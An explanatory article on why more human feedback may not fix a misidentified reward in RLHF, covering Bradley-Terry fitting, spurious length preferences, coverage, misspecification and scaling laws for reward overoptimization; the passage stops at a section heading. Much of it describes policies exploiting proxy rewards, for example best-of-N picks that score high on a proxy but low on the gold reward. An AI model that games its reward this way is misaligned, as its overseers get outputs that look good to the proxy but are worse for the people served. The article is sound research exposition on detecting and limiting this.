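# When more human feedback fails to fix a misidentified objective

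## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems toward goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. People compare two outputs at a time and say which is better. A program infers a reward function from these choices (a rule that gives each output a number, higher meaning better), and further training shifts the AI system toward outputs with high numbers. The method took its present form in 2017 and within a few years became a standard step in building chatbots such as ChatGPT. In mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, developers now often reward correct answers directly. Software cannot check helpfulness, safety and tone in the same way, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) consider human judgment still necessary for them in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey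 of the field for statisticians.

The inferred reward can agree with the recorded human choices and still favor bad behavior once training optimizes hard for it. It is then a misidentified objective. Collecting more choices sometimes fixes this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), an early catalogue of RLHF's limits, gives a reason why it may not: many different rewards can fit the feedback even with infinite training data. The paper classes this problem as "fundamental", meaning that no version of RLHF fully solves it.

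### From choices to a trained policy

Training starts from a language model that has learned from large amounts of text and from example answers written by people. Researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, and they call this starting model the reference policy. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better, and each such judgment is called a comparison.

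Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, which is more accurate but also many times longer and more cautious. We can't tell from this single label whether the person preferred it for its accuracy, its length or its caution.

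Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

When options A and B have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Inconsistent choices are useful because the rate at which people pick A shows how much better it is.

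The program then uses maximum likelihood to pick the candidate reward under which the recorded choices are most probable.

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}_i) - r(\text{loser}_i)\big)$$

In practice $r$ is a neural network called the reward model. Developers commonly build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. If they freeze everything below that layer, fitting the reward model reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

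Finally the policy trains against the fitted reward. It maximizes its average reward minus a penalty, $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The new probability of each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is its old probability, scaled up or down according to its reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this relationship into the Bradley-Terry model and trains the policy on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. DPO and training with a separate reward model use the same comparisons, so neither can learn a preference that is missing from them.

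Some ambiguity in the reward does no damage. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices, and no number of comparisons within that prompt will reveal the shift. The policy does not change either, because the factor $e^{5/\tau}$ multiplies every answer to the prompt and drops out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that the shift can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. Two rewards that predict the same distribution of feedback are observationally equivalent, and theorists have worked out formal classes of such rewards. The ambiguity does damage when equivalent rewards disagree about which answer to the same prompt is better.

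### Error that shrinks and error that stays

Suppose the comparisons are i.i.d., meaning that each is drawn independently from the same source. A reward fitted to $n$ of them can differ from the true one because $n$ noisy labels are only a sample. The resulting estimation error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many labels cut it by a factor of about ten.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ features. With high probability, the error in the weights is at most a constant times about $\sqrt{d/n}$. But their measure of error counts a mistake in the weights only to the extent that the compared answers differed in the corresponding features. If no pair differed in some direction, the weights can be off by any amount in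 that direction without affecting the bound.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reaches the same result by a different argument. It bounds the squared error in the estimated reward differences, summed over all compared pairs, by a quantity that depends on the number of candidate rewards and does not grow with $n$. The typical error per pair must then fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bound covers only pairs that somebody compared.

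The identification gap is what remains when $n$ is infinite. A source identifies the reward if unlimited data from it would rule out all but one reward, up to harmless shifts. If several rewards remain, the reward is only partially identified. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the first identifiability results for the Bradley-Terry model to a 1957 paper by Ford. For a fixed set of items, such as chess players, the condition for identification is that the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any player to any other. If two leagues never play each other, even millions of games within each league give no basis for ranking a player in one against a player in the other.

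Most language-model answers are unique, so a reward model has to connect them through shared features. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that comparing learned rewards is meaningful only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons.

### Good long answers and bad short ones

A two-number example shows the gap at its plainest. Let the reward of an answer be

$$r = a \cdot \text{quality} + b \cdot \text{length},$$

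where quality is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The person labeling cares only about quality, so the true weights $(a, b)$ are (1, 0). Every pair in the dataset sets a good long answer against a bad short one.

The difference in reward is then always $a + b$, so the labels only provide information about that sum. The person picks the good long answer 73% of the time under (1, 0), under (0, 1), which rewards length alone, and under (−2, 3), which penalizes quality, so all three fit the labels equally well. The standard error of the estimate of $a + b$ falls from about 0.23 with a hundred labels to about 0.0007 with ten million, but even ten million labels provide no information about $a - b$.

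| Pair (first against second) | Reward difference | First chosen if (1, 0) | First chosen if (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good long, bad short | a + b | 73% | 73% |
| Good short, bad long | a − b | 73% | 27% |
| Long, short, equally good | b | 50% | 73% |

The ambiguity now affects the trained policy. If the reference policy gives good short answers and bad long ones equally often, and the penalty weight $\tau$ is 0.25, training on (1, 0) yields a policy that gives the good short answer about 55 times as often as the bad long one. Training on (0, 1) reverses the ratio. The person's wishes have little influence on which reward the fit produces. Plain gradient descent starting from zero would stop at (0.5, 0.5), which scores a good short answer and a bad long one equally.

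Fifty comparisons of good short answers against bad long ones, as in the second row of the table, fix the problem that ten million comparisons of the wrong kind could not. The chance that the person fails to favor the good short answers in most of the fifty is under one in a thousand.

The third row also works, and Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) build a training method on it in *Selective Tie Learning*. They describe two ways in which DPO comes to rely on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label without bearing on quality. Either the feature itself tends to favor the winner, or it correlates with features that do. Both are properties of the data distribution, so more data from that distribution removes neither. They therefore add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature, with the winner chosen by coin flip. In the example, a tie forces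 $b$ toward zero, and the existing labels then fix $a$ at 1. However, somebody must already suspect length in order to build pairs that vary only in length.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish perfect correlation, where no estimator can separate the two effects, from strong correlation, where separating them takes a great deal of data. If one pair in a thousand compares a good short answer with a bad long one, then 50,000 ordinary comparisons contain about fifty that help separate quality from length. Collecting more ordinary comparisons does help in this case, but it takes about a thousand labels to get each useful one.

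Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested nearly the same example on simulated robot arms. The arm should handle the larger of two cubes, which in training was always red for picking up and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. A standard Bradley-Terry fit predicted held-out preferences with at least 98% accuracy on all four tasks. When the experimenters swapped the colors, accuracy fell to 54% on the picking task, about what guessing would give, but stayed at 99% on pushing. An unidentified reward can therefore turn out correct, but the training data don't show whether it has. Accuracy fell further with camera images as input, from 100% to 5% on the pulling task, which means that the learned reward depended almost entirely on color.

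Hwang and colleagues also raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 in a two-task version, and the standard methods improved only marginally. Their own method attaches a reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") and trains the model to explain the preference through that reason. Its accuracy on picking with swapped colors rose from 82% at 1,000 comparisons to 91% at 2,000. The extra comparisons became useful once the reasons established what the preferences were about. However, the reasons were synthetic and always correct, and hurried annotators can't be expected to match that.

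### Volume, diversity and coverage

"More feedback" can mean more volume, diversity or coverage, and these have different effects. Volume is the number of judgments. Diversity is how varied the people, prompts and outputs are. Coverage is whether the data include the outputs that the policy may come to produce. In the quality-and-length example, volume was enormous, but coverage failed because the data never included good short answers, which a policy can write.

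Collecting more comparisons reduces estimation error, but some comparisons contribute much more than others. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the information in one comparison grows with the difference between the two answers' features and with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. A pair that splits people 98% to 2% carries about a thirteenth of the information in an evenly split pair with the same feature difference.

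Diversity is harder to define, and Casper and colleagues list defining it as an open problem. The robot experiment shows one form of diversity that helps. Hwang and colleagues trained a single standard reward model on images from all four tasks. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so color no longer predicted the answer across all four tasks. Accuracy on the pulling task with swapped colors rose from 5% to 59%, without any reasons attached to the comparisons.

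Variety among annotators works in a similar way, up to a point. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under further technical assumptions, the features that matter can be separated from spurious ones if every labeler responds to all the features that matter and no spurious feature influences every labeler. A thousand annotators who are all biased toward long answers do not meet the second condition, however much they differ in other respects.

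Coverage has the most precise definitions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow the positivity condition from causal inference, which requires every combination of prompt and answers to have some chance of appearing in the data. This is practically impossible for free text, so they require it only for every combination of the underlying features, assuming those features determine the reward. The example fails even this weaker condition.

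Zhu and colleagues instead measure how well the comparisons span the features of the answers the best policy would give. Even with good coverage, the standard recipe of maximizing the fitted reward can fail. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which the resulting policy loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward at every sample size above one. It fails because a poorly covered answer can have the highest estimated reward by luck. A policy that lowers each answer's estimated reward in proportion to how poorly the data cover it has a loss that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

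Training a policy tends to make this worse. It moves the policy toward answers that were rare or absent in the original data, where the fitted reward is least reliable. Past some point, the true reward may fall while the learned one keeps rising (overoptimization). Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot rule this out, because those comparisons come from the old distribution. To choose more informative comparisons, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst. In the quality-and-length example, this rule would first select a comparison between a good short answer and a bad long one.

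### When the model of the human is wrong

All of this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that the right reward is among the candidates. When either assumption fails, maximum likelihood still converges to the distribution closest to the truth in KL divergence among those the model can express. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive this result. As $n$ grows, the average log-likelihood of each candidate approaches a constant minus the KL divergence from the true distribution of the data to the candidate's, so maximizing the likelihood minimizes the divergence. For comparisons, the fit converges to the reward whose predicted choices best match the real ones. The estimate approaches this reward at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, so the error bars narrow around it whether or not it is the true reward.

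Casper and colleagues give a simple example. Outputs of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Outputs of type B are worth 10 when the evaluator notices their merit, which happens 40% of the time, and otherwise look worthless. B is better on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. This matches the evaluator's choice rates exactly but ranks the two types in the wrong order. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise without correcting the order.

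The set of candidate rewards can also cause failure, even when people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, which can raise the first response's score only by lowering the second's and doesn't affect the third's. Most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses. To match them, DPO raises the first response's score, which lowers the score of the second, the best of the three. The trained policy has a lower average reward than the untrained one, even with infinite clean data.

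Which response the fit ranks highest here depends on how often each pair is compared. If most comparisons had been between the first response and the second, the same fit would have ranked the second highest. When the model is correct and the comparisons identify the reward, the mix of comparisons mainly affects how fast the estimate converges. When the model is wrong, the mix also affects what the estimate converges to, so adding data in new proportions can help even when adding more in the old proportions cannot.

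It is less clear how much a wrong model of the human harms reward inference in general. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies too many steps ahead for them to plan for. A program that assumes the person plans almost rationally infers that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in the model of the human can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary picks them. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Where those assumptions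 hold, a more accurate model of how people choose reduces an error that would remain if we only collected more of their choices.

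## Simulated labels from a known reward

Suppose every label comes from one fixed, known reward. Labels then cost almost nothing and avoid the problems of human judgment, so if adding more can fix a misidentified objective anywhere, it should do so here. Researchers can measure how well this works by training on the labels and scoring the resulting answers with the reward that produced them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that later work copies. Measuring overoptimization takes more human labels than they could afford, so they replaced the human labelers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. Researchers call such a stand-in a gold reward. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with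 the higher gold score as the winner. They then used these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

### Pushing against a proxy

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change, but the returned answers have a different distribution from its ordinary ones, and the KL divergence between the two is

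$$K_N = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

Gao and colleagues print a small example with a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about tornadoes and sharp debris. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score had fallen to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score was close to

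$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The gain rises at first with slope $\alpha$, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and any optimization past the peak is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but at much larger KL divergences.

Ordinary estimation error explains part of this curve. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score partly selects for high noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score still rises, but on average only half as fast as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be wrong about the particular answers that optimization finds. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall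 to answers unlike those in the training data. Their example is a proxy that learns from its data that longer answers are better and keeps favoring length past the point where this is true.

Proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and overoptimized less. Below about 2,000 comparisons, however, proxies of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance. Chance gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold score, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a much better gold score. So the improvement came from new comparisons, not longer training. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the proxy grew, but no comparably clean rule for the number of comparisons.

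New comparisons can also cover different kinds of answers from the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a gold reward in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote new answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and a new proxy learned from the labels. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. A proxy trained only on the fourth round's comparisons prevented that collapse with no more data than the first proxy had. Its data came from a policy that had already been optimized, so they covered more of the answers that further optimization would produce. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, but progress still slowed after the third round and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

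### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

The missing rule for data size arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from the reference policy. They prove it in a simplified model and then test it on language models.

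In the simplified model there is a large stock of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability $p$. Somebody picks $M$ pairs of responses without knowing their rewards and gets a label for each pair. The reference policy knows nothing about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy can use the labels in any way at all, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which its average gold reward exceeds $\mu$. Aouad and colleagues prove that

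$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds $\Delta$ twice, once using $K$ and once using $M$.

The bound from $K$ starts with a standard inequality. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any quantity $f$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Let $P$ describe the trained policy's choices and $Q$ the reference policy's, and set $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so $R$ is normally distributed under $Q$ and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Hence $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

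$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the bound from $M$, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Rewards are independent, so the labels give no information about any other response, and choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. The policy can only gain by choosing among the compared responses that answer the prompt. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Then $\Delta$ is at most the average of $Z$, and for any positive $t$

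$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \;\le\; \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; \ln\big(1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\big) \;\le\; \ln(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest term by the sum of all the terms, of which there are at most $2M$, each counting with probability $p$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

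and the best choice of $t$ turns this into $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

The second argument does not depend on what the labels are, so it holds for noiseless labels and would still hold if the annotator wrote down the exact gold reward of every response in the dataset. The limit comes from the responses that nobody compared. Adding comparisons covers more responses, but the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, so each new batch is less likely than the last to contain a new best response.

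Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. Their construction takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, so 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses completely. If all of them answer the prompt and $K$ is large enough, the best one is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the ceiling is 5.2. As $M$ and $K$ grow, the construction and the ceiling differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$. Labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model give the same law. Ranking each response by the share of comparisons it wins averages out the noise, and the loss from ranking errors shrinks to zero as the number of responses grows.

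The formula also implies that the KL budget for optimization should be close to $\ln(pM)$. A much smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a much larger one risks overoptimization without raising the ceiling. For best-of-N selection, $K$ is about $\ln N - 1$, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among about ten times as many candidates.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion from a similar model by counting bits. A dataset of $M$ two-way choices holds at most $M$ bits, so a proxy inferred from it can't contain more than $M$ bits of information about the true reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent that maximizes a proxy with too little information causes catastrophic outcomes, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this.

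The exact form of these results depends on the reward being normally distributed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the reward is known and normally distributed, the best possible gain is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the upper limit on the gain is higher when very high rewards are more common than under a normal distribution. The gold scores in Aouad and colleagues' experiment were not quite normal, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones on the four prompts they examined.

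### Testing the law on language models

The gold reward was NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses, which made 300 separate pairs. The smallest dataset used two of these prompts, for 600 comparisons, and the largest used all 1,000, for 300,000. A noisy version of the experiment sampled each pair's winner from a Bradley-Terry model based on the gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels from their noiseless values.

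Aouad and colleagues then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, with N up to 8,192. They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any N. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses by their proxy scores and approximates what ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce. For each setting, they fitted a curve $a + b f(M)$ to the results from ten datasets of different sizes, trying four choices of $f$. The table gives the share of variance each curve explained ($R^2$) in six of the ten settings.

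| Proxy | Labels | Selection | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

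The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. After correction for multiple tests, the difference in fit between these two was significant for the larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not in any of the four settings with the smallest proxy (0.6 billion parameters). With that proxy, $\log M$ fits slightly better in both noisy settings. The two are hard to distinguish because, when scaled to agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, the curves never differ between those points by more than about 4% of the total rise.

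Both curves are very flat. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 40%, from about 2.53 to 3.55. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million comparisons, would raise it to 3.86. On the fitted curve, this would add about 30% of the gain from the 500-fold increase, or 37% if the gain follows $\log M$ instead. Doubling $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from its value at 300,000 comparisons would take $300{,}000^4$ comparisons, or about $8\times10^{21}$.

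I would be wary of extrapolating that far in any case.

All four candidate curves grow without limit, but the real gain is bounded, because no proxy can do better than choosing among the 8,192 responses by the gold reward itself. If a prompt's gold scores were normally distributed, choosing this way would give a gain of about 3.8 standard deviations.

The experiment also differs from the theory in where the policy's gain comes from. In the theory, the policy gains only by choosing responses that appeared in the comparisons. The experiment used new test prompts, so the proxy had never seen a comparison involving any of the responses it scored, and the entire gain came from features it had learned on other prompts. The theory draws every reward independently, so it has no such features, and only $p$ crudely represents how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If the reward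 were a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, as in the theorem by Zhu and colleagues, enough well-chosen comparisons would determine the weights. The proxy could then score every response correctly, including those that nobody compared, and only $K$ would limit the gain. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve over this range than for the theory's explanation of it.

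Volume and diversity also rose together, because every increase in $M$ came from adding prompts, with comparisons per prompt fixed at 300. The results don't show how well 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would work, and they could work much less well than the same number spread over a thousand prompts.

Two further choices make the measured gains optimistic. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to locate each peak, which a developer working with human labels can't do. They also did not train a policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N selection comes close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, whereas three common training methods, including DPO, fell well short.

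### What a gold reward leaves out

All of these labels come from a single consistent scalar reward, and even the noisy ones follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the gold scores as the true rewards. Wrong labels are most likely when two responses are almost equally good, and they don't favor any particular kind of response, so they average out over many comparisons. The amount of noise is realistic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, and flips 25% of the labels in its own version of Gao and colleagues' experiment to imitate this. But human disagreement is not all noise. Annotators may want different things, share a bias toward long answers, or lack the information to notice a mistake, and none of this can happen when one reward model produces every label.

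The gold reward is an estimate of what people prefer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the 70-billion-parameter gold model's training data in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people judged each of about 40,000 pairs of responses. The team discarded outlying judgments and dropped a pair if the three closest judgments still disagreed by too much, which removed much of the human disagreement before the gold model was trained. The largest proxy dataset had 300,000 labels, over seven times the number of human-judged pairs. Because the gold model produced these labels, the extra ones give more information about that model without adding any about people's preferences.

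Gao and colleagues' riddle shows how the gold labels can differ from what people want. The best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water into its cavity. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment counts this as an improvement, and a proxy trained on unlimited gold labels would learn to prefer the pothole. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

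Mistakes of this kind are also harder to detect than the ones a simulation produces. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data, varying only their random starting points and the order of the examples, and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores. This stopped best-of-N selection from overoptimizing, even with 25% of the labels flipped and N as high as 12,500, without any extra comparisons. The method works because the five proxies make different mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Averaging the five scores was less reliable and still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more and more proxies removes their independent errors but leaves any error they share. If the annotators preferred the pothole, all five proxies would learn to score it highly, and comparing their scores would not reveal the mistake.

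## Millions of real preference pairs

Real preference data come from paid labelers, forum voters and chatbot users, who judge by different standards and with different amounts of care. Aouad and colleagues found that with simulated labels, the achievable gain keeps growing, but only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Adding more real labels sometimes brings steady improvement and sometimes none.

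Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to compare about 64,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 of these comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued, ten times as much data would add 3.7 points. A bias toward longer summaries remained. When people edited a summary to improve it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

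By 2024 there were many public preference datasets, and their size was a poor guide to their value. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on samples of different sizes from four of these datasets and tested the models on RewardBench, a widely used collection of test pairs. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For most datasets and tasks, adding more pairs from the same source brought no improvement. How well the pairs suited the test mattered more than how many there were, since SafeRLHF led on safety questions and HH-RLHF led on reasoning at every sample size.

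### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

The largest study of preference data volume, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses votes instead of paid labels. It takes about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as the winner. The team trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured how their loss on test sets made by others changed as the training data grew.

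Three of the test sets contain planted flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a fluent answer to a slightly different question. On these, every model's loss fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. There are also six objective test sets, with answers that software or an answer key can check. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two and got worse on harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions, and the smallest model improved on none.

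More data did not help any model on the three subjective test sets, where losses leveled off early or rose. One set consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Another, HelpSteer2, has judgments from trained annotators, and the third has labels from GPT-4.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style is a large part of the reason. On StackExchange, longer answers tend to win. Early in training, the model was already right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the pairs in which the shorter one had. The first figure then barely changed, while the second kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of data. So the model first learned to prefer longer answers and spent most of its training learning the exceptions, and more data helped because it contained those exceptions.

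A model that relies less on length can do worse on a test whose graders like length. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 70 of 100 test pairs, and the graders pick it every time. In the other 30 pairs, they pick the longer, worse answer 20 times. A reward that follows quality alone matches the graders on 80 pairs, and a reward that follows length alone matches them on 90. Some of the Arena labels are also plainly wrong. In one pair, both answers address the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The voter preferred a bogus proof to a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). The trained model scored the counterexample higher, which counts as an error on the test.

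Is the flat curve then a fault of the test? Only partly, I think the evidence suggests.

To separate style from substance, the team predicted the test labels from the model's scores together with differences in length and formatting. With style accounted for, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the Arena votes, as expected from its results elsewhere. More training data still brought no improvement, which Wang, Lin and colleagues call an open question. The adjustment also made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose curve was just as flat, so a preference for longer responses can't explain that result.

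The models also had room to improve at predicting the Arena votes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on StackExchange pairs predicts about 63% of them, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on other data (Skywork-Reward-V2, discussed below) predicts 80%. The most likely explanation is that StackExchange voters and Arena voters want partly different things, so ten times as many StackExchange votes would mostly help a model predict StackExchange voters more accurately.

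The amount of data that looks best also depends on the judge. Wang, Lin and colleagues used successive versions of the 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 answers to each question in two benchmarks with AI judges. On AlpacaEval, whose judge looks only for the best output from a human perspective, results peaked after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to favor concise answers, they kept improving until 10 million. The benchmarks also use different questions, so the judges' instructions may not explain the whole difference.

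### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

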